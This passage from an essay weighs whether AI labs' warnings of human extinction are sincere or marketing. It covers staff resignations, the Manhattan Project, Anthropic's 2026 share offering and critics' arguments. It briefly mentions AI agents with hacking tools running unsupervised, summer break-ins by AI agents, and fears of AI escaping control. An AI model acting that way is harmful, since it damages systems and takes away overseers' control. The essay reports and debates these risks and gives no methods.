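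These cases suggest that whether people leave depends more on trust, in this wider sense, than on fear. But the evidence is thin. People who have resigned can criticise a company more freely than its employees can, so they will seem less trusting even if they aren't. Practical matters also affect who can leave. A researcher on an American work visa may have only 60 days after leaving to find another employer, and a parent with a mortgage may share all of Coxon's opinions but be unable to afford to quit.

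Researchers could anonymously survey lab staff about their p(doom) and their trust in the company's plan, then record who had left two years later. If trust matters more than fear, it should predict who leaves among people with the same p(doom). If fear matters more, the most frightened should leave first even when they trust the plan.

Some employees who stay still object. Many more lab employees signed the July letter about the pace of AI development than have publicly resigned over the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that worried staff organise. If a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would have to negotiate. Employees of different labs could also agree to refuse the same dangerous project, which might be legally easier than an agreement between the companies. Engineers could then no longer justify the work by saying that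 a rival's staff would do it if they refused. But the tactic depends on the employees who are hardest to replace, many of whom have the most to lose.

### The Manhattan Project

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a similar choice. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and his reasoning was very close to "better us than them". In 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and he later worked on the American project himself.

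Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of that year it was clear to him that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, so he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Nearly everyone else kept working after the war with Germany ended in May 1945, until the bomb was ready.

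In 1985, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. He thought most scientists were not troubled and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

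Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later said he could not understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered. He recalled that leaving "simply was not in the air". He seems to have stayed more out of loyalty and habit than considered judgement.

People who join a project because they fear a rival can therefore stay after the fear has gone. An AI researcher who says she would stop if the other labs stopped may be sincere, but many physicists might have said the same about Germany in 1943. Szilard stayed, but in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had learned the surrender terms and refused them. Truman almost certainly did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

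The physicists' situation differed from that of AI researchers in several ways. Allied agents could search German laboratories and establish that there was no bomb. Frontier labs have several rivals that are openly building more powerful models, so an AI researcher may never learn that her reason for building AI no longer holds. The physicists had no shares in the bomb. They also could not move to a more careful bomb project, as Leike moved to Anthropic, or explain themselves in public. Rotblat had to agree not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

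The physicists also feared a different danger. They mainly worried about what people would do with a working bomb, while someone who fears a takeover worries about what the AI itself will do. The nearest equivalent at the time was Edward Teller's suggestion in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations soon indicated that it would not. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the writer Pearl Buck that they would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Hindsight or Buck's retelling may have shaped that threshold. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times as high, and there is no comparable calculation that could lower it.

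## Is the fear sincere, or is it marketing?

In September 2026, weeks before an expected share offering by his employer, Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw the post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate fear marketing. For years before that, critics had accused AI companies of profiting from fear.

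### The case against the companies

A warning that AI may overpower humanity is also a claim that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors hope to hear. A reader of Katja Grace's history of the idea, *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, commented that the subject suits chief executives because it implies that AI is worth all the investment without sounding self-serving.

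Other critics say the warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the open letter that asked labs to pause. They complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to an article on Flux, one reason AI's makers raise the alarm is that companies sacrifice far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with present harms.

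The warnings may also lead to laws that help large companies. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some big technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", made the same charge against Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to the essay in which Jack Clark called himself "deeply afraid". Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to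 The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

### Three claims in one

People who call the fear "marketing" may mean any of three things:

- Companies invented the fear to make money.
- People really are afraid, and companies use the fear to make money.
- The fear is mistaken, whatever anyone's motives.

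AI companies may profit from the fear of AI takeover, but they did not invent it. A company can exaggerate the danger in its marketing while its leaders sincerely fear it. Finding out whether the danger is real requires studying AI itself rather than the companies that build it.

People combine these claims in different ways. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) draws on his long experience of judging corporate statements and concludes that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical. Shapira accepts that the danger is real, but he thinks Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on, and that its example makes building AI seem acceptable for anyone.

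### How people received the September warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Hubinger's reply reached people who had never heard of p(doom). Forlini reports that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence, and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices.

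Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said people who warn about AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a remark Hong (2026) uses as the title of his report. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, Huang puts the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%. He also suggests that companies asking for a slowdown want protection from liability for harm their products cause.

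The timing is somewhat suspicious, but Hubinger's post doesn't suit an advertisement, because he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to fix it. A company advertising its power and caution would probably have claimed to be close to a solution. US law also restricts how companies may promote their shares before an offering, so a secret campaign through employees' posts would be risky. Coxon is even less likely to have been promoting Anthropic, because he had left the company and given up his unvested shares.

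### Tests of sincerity

A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would probably have given it too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders mean what they say. She believes a sincere company has a 95% chance of mentioning existential risk in its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, and that an insincere company with careful lawyers might have a 90% chance. When she finds the warning, her estimate that the leaders are sincere rises only to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%.

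Now suppose that frightened founders have a 20% chance of turning down a higher offer for their company to secure safety conditions, while founders who are pretending have a 2% chance. If they turn it down, her estimate that their fear is sincere rises from 50% to 20/(20 + 2), or about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an expensive decision is stronger evidence of sincerity than any number of interviews.

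The table applies the same questions to five companies.

| Company | Did its leaders voice the fear before it had a product? | What did they say in private? | What did they give up? | Did the message change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, Legg in 2008 and 2011 | Founders demanded safety conditions from buyers | A higher offer from Facebook | No clear change |
| OpenAI | Yes, Altman in February 2015 | Emails mention extinction, but rivals more often | Training time in 2026, after security failures | Softer by 2024, stronger in 2026 |
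| Anthropic | Partly; Amodei wrote about accidents in 2016 | Few documents; staff describe real fear | About six weeks before its next large training run | Softer in 2024, stronger in 2026 |
| xAI | Yes, Musk from 2014 | Emails and texts mostly about rivals and money | Little, though Musk gave $10 million to safety research in 2015 | No clear change |
| Meta | No, Zuckerberg has dismissed it | He asked Musk to tone down his warnings | Does not apply | Slightly less dismissive |

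### Before there was anything to sell

Grace's history shows that AI companies did not invent the fear. In 2008, two years before DeepMind existed, she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky to hear a better case for spending her life on AI risk. She then spent years arguing about it with people who had no AI product. In 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, the researchers in her first survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

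These early worriers had some financial interest in the fear, since Yudkowsky's institute depended on donors who shared his concern. But some of them tried to stop the companies that are now accused of inventing the idea. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models. Amodei had therefore heard the argument years before Anthropic existed, but we can't tell from this whether he believed it.

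Altman's early statements are harder to interpret. Four months after calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he said publicly that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes this in his December 2024 essay for Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Someone who was frightened might joke like this, but so might someone who found the idea exciting and useful.

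In the comments on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy, a reader argued that Altman's conduct is consistent with having hyped the risk to win support for OpenAI, then stopped talking about it once he had more to gain from ignoring safety. Lovely largely accepted that this may have happened. He still guesses that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and the view fits what else we know about him.

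### Private words

In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, Coxon denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt. He says many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, but that he has heard the same people express fear in private. If the fear were a performance for the public, they would drop it in private.

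An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely something similar. He had discussed the matter in very private settings with "basically everyone relevant" and found the concern was "usually" genuine. Neither account is independent evidence, because both men worked in the industry they describe and Coxon shares the fear. OpenAI's early emails are more reliable evidence, and Greg Brockman's remark about extinction, under the heading "Moral high ground", supports the claim that companies make use of a real fear.

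Denying the danger can also be marketing. According to Lovely, who cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought Yann LeCun and other Facebook researchers for support. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. Zuckerberg's public and private views match, so he is probably sincere. But he had a commercial reason to play down the danger before critics began accusing his rivals of exaggerating it.

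### What did it cost them?

DeepMind's founders made the clearest sacrifice when they turned down Facebook's higher offer. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weaker evidence of sincerity because they followed security failures. It is hard to name a comparable sacrifice by xAI.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's record. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight that summer, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay about pacing the frontier. It also reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went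 to safety work.

Six per cent looks small for a company that warns of a danger to all humanity. But some safety work needs little computing power, so the share of staff time could be much higher. The sample week also came before Anthropic moved staff to safety in the autumn.

Leaders who accept the "better us than them" argument may keep building AI even though they fear it. The cost test therefore works best on measures that would make AI safer without giving up the lead, such as spending more on safety research. A company that believed its own warnings should adopt many of these measures even if they reduced its profits.

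### Do others with something to sell say it too?

If fear of extinction sold AI, the companies that earn the most from AI should be spreading that fear. Lovely looked for warnings of extinction from the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies and found that Musk was the only one then in charge who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Huang told The New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

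There were partial exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told an interviewer that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. But most of these executives talked about benefits and manageable risks, as sellers usually do. In September 2026, Amazon declined to support an industry-wide slowdown, even though it owns part of Anthropic and would gain if Anthropic's warnings attracted investors.

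Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, while a new lab with no product had to persuade investors that something enormous was coming. A company known for safety may also gain from fear that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI.

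A shared cause may also explain part of the pattern. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely both to start AI companies and to worry about AI. Founders would then sound more frightened than the heads of older companies even if nobody had used the fear to raise money.

### Did the message soften as revenue grew?

Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI became more valuable. If Anyone Builds It points out that in 2023 he told Congress about concerns such as privacy, disinformation and jobs, but not the threat to humanity's existence. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. That November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. When Fox News later asked him about AI telling people they were no longer in charge, he said this did not seem to be "where things are heading".

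Amodei changed his emphasis too. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about how good the world could become with AI, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer. Lovely thinks Amodei is more worried than any of the other executives, except perhaps Musk. He suspects that investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on the companies as they grew, though he allows that the two men may simply have become more optimistic.

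This softening is some evidence against the claim that fear sells. If it did, the warnings should have grown stronger as the companies sought more money. But the softening also suggests that these leaders adjust what they say to suit their business, and so might say less than they believe. The trend then reversed, and by September 2026 Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace, although their companies were far bigger than in 2024. The summer's break-ins by AI agents explain the reversal at least as well as the coming share offerings do.

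Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check, because a company uses its prospectus to tell investors what it thinks will make them buy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni count about 38 pages of risks in the 277-page prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common, and a company that warns its investors is harder to sue.

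Anthropic also describes many of these dangers as problems for its business. For instance, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company says that models might develop too quickly for it to put safeguards in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation or a damaged reputation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger more than the company's public statements do. If Anthropic were using existential risk as marketing, one would expect it to say more about that risk in a document meant to sell shares.

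However, Anthropic also promotes the power of its AI to investors. It tells them about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. This is an early form of the recursive self-improvement that Amodei warns about. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which says the company is racing to build what it warns about. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while boasting to investors of a "competitive advantage", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

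The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, announced the new statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The Center is very unlikely to think the danger was invented for marketing. It objects that Anthropic uses a real danger to win trust it hasn't earned. Some signers, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have interests of their own. The offering still went ahead, raising $81.3 billion and valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

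### Did the fear bring friendly laws?

If the companies spread fear to obtain regulation, they should welcome it when legislators propose it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, although Altman had suggested licences for powerful models in 2023.

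Anthropic fits the accusation better because it has supported new laws, including California's Senate Bill 53 in 2025. But that law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of the opposite, lobbying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Huang also thinks companies want relief from existing laws, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic wants more laws. A company could want both, for example a mild national law that replaces stricter ones. Finding out what each company wants would require comparing the changes it asked for with its commercial interests, because its speeches about extinction can't settle the question.

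### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru and Bender's worry about distraction matters even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

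Participants worried much more about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. When Hoes announced the result, she called the concern about catastrophe "sci-fi doom", and she was not trying to defend the people who hold it.

This is good evidence that a person can worry about both present and long-term risks. But survey participants can express as many worries as they like, while a senator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose. Headlines in a survey also have less influence than years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes draws the suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

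Warning about extinction may not be a good way to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want stronger public engagement with AI, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. Their message tests support talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. A company that wanted voters to demand regulation would do better to warn them about unemployment, though investors might respond differently.

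### Sincere people can be wrong

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the fear is mistaken but mostly sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which he published the day after Coxon resigned, he argues that the real danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that developers give hacking tools, free from most safeguards and run for days without supervision. Newport believes that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop this work and lose almost no revenue. Since they don't, he concludes that profit is not their main motive, and blames a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

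In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport grants that OpenAI may also have wanted an impressive test result before a share offering. But the more he talks to people connected with the labs, the more he thinks futurist ideas drive their recklessness. He expects this recklessness to lead to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Newport's account explains why people would warn of a disaster and still risk it, but he gives no evidence that the labs could stop with so little loss. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to do this work whether it is motivated by belief or profit, so its willingness to do it doesn't show which matters more.

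Whether Newport is right that the fear is mistaken depends on what AI systems can do, not on the motives of chief executives. *If Anyone Builds It* points out, in response to the cynics, that a company could exploit talk of danger and still be building something dangerous. The same argument applies to Newport, since people with strange beliefs about a digital god could still build a machine that nobody can control.

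Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that larger language models alone won't get there. One reader overstated recent progress in replying that models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best model at 62.7% in its like-for-like setting, and at 99.9% only with extra software features that OpenAI had designed. Even 62.7% is a large gain in six months, and it makes it harder to share Newport's confidence that superintelligence is far away. But a model that can solve puzzles can't necessarily escape human control, so much of the disagreement remains.
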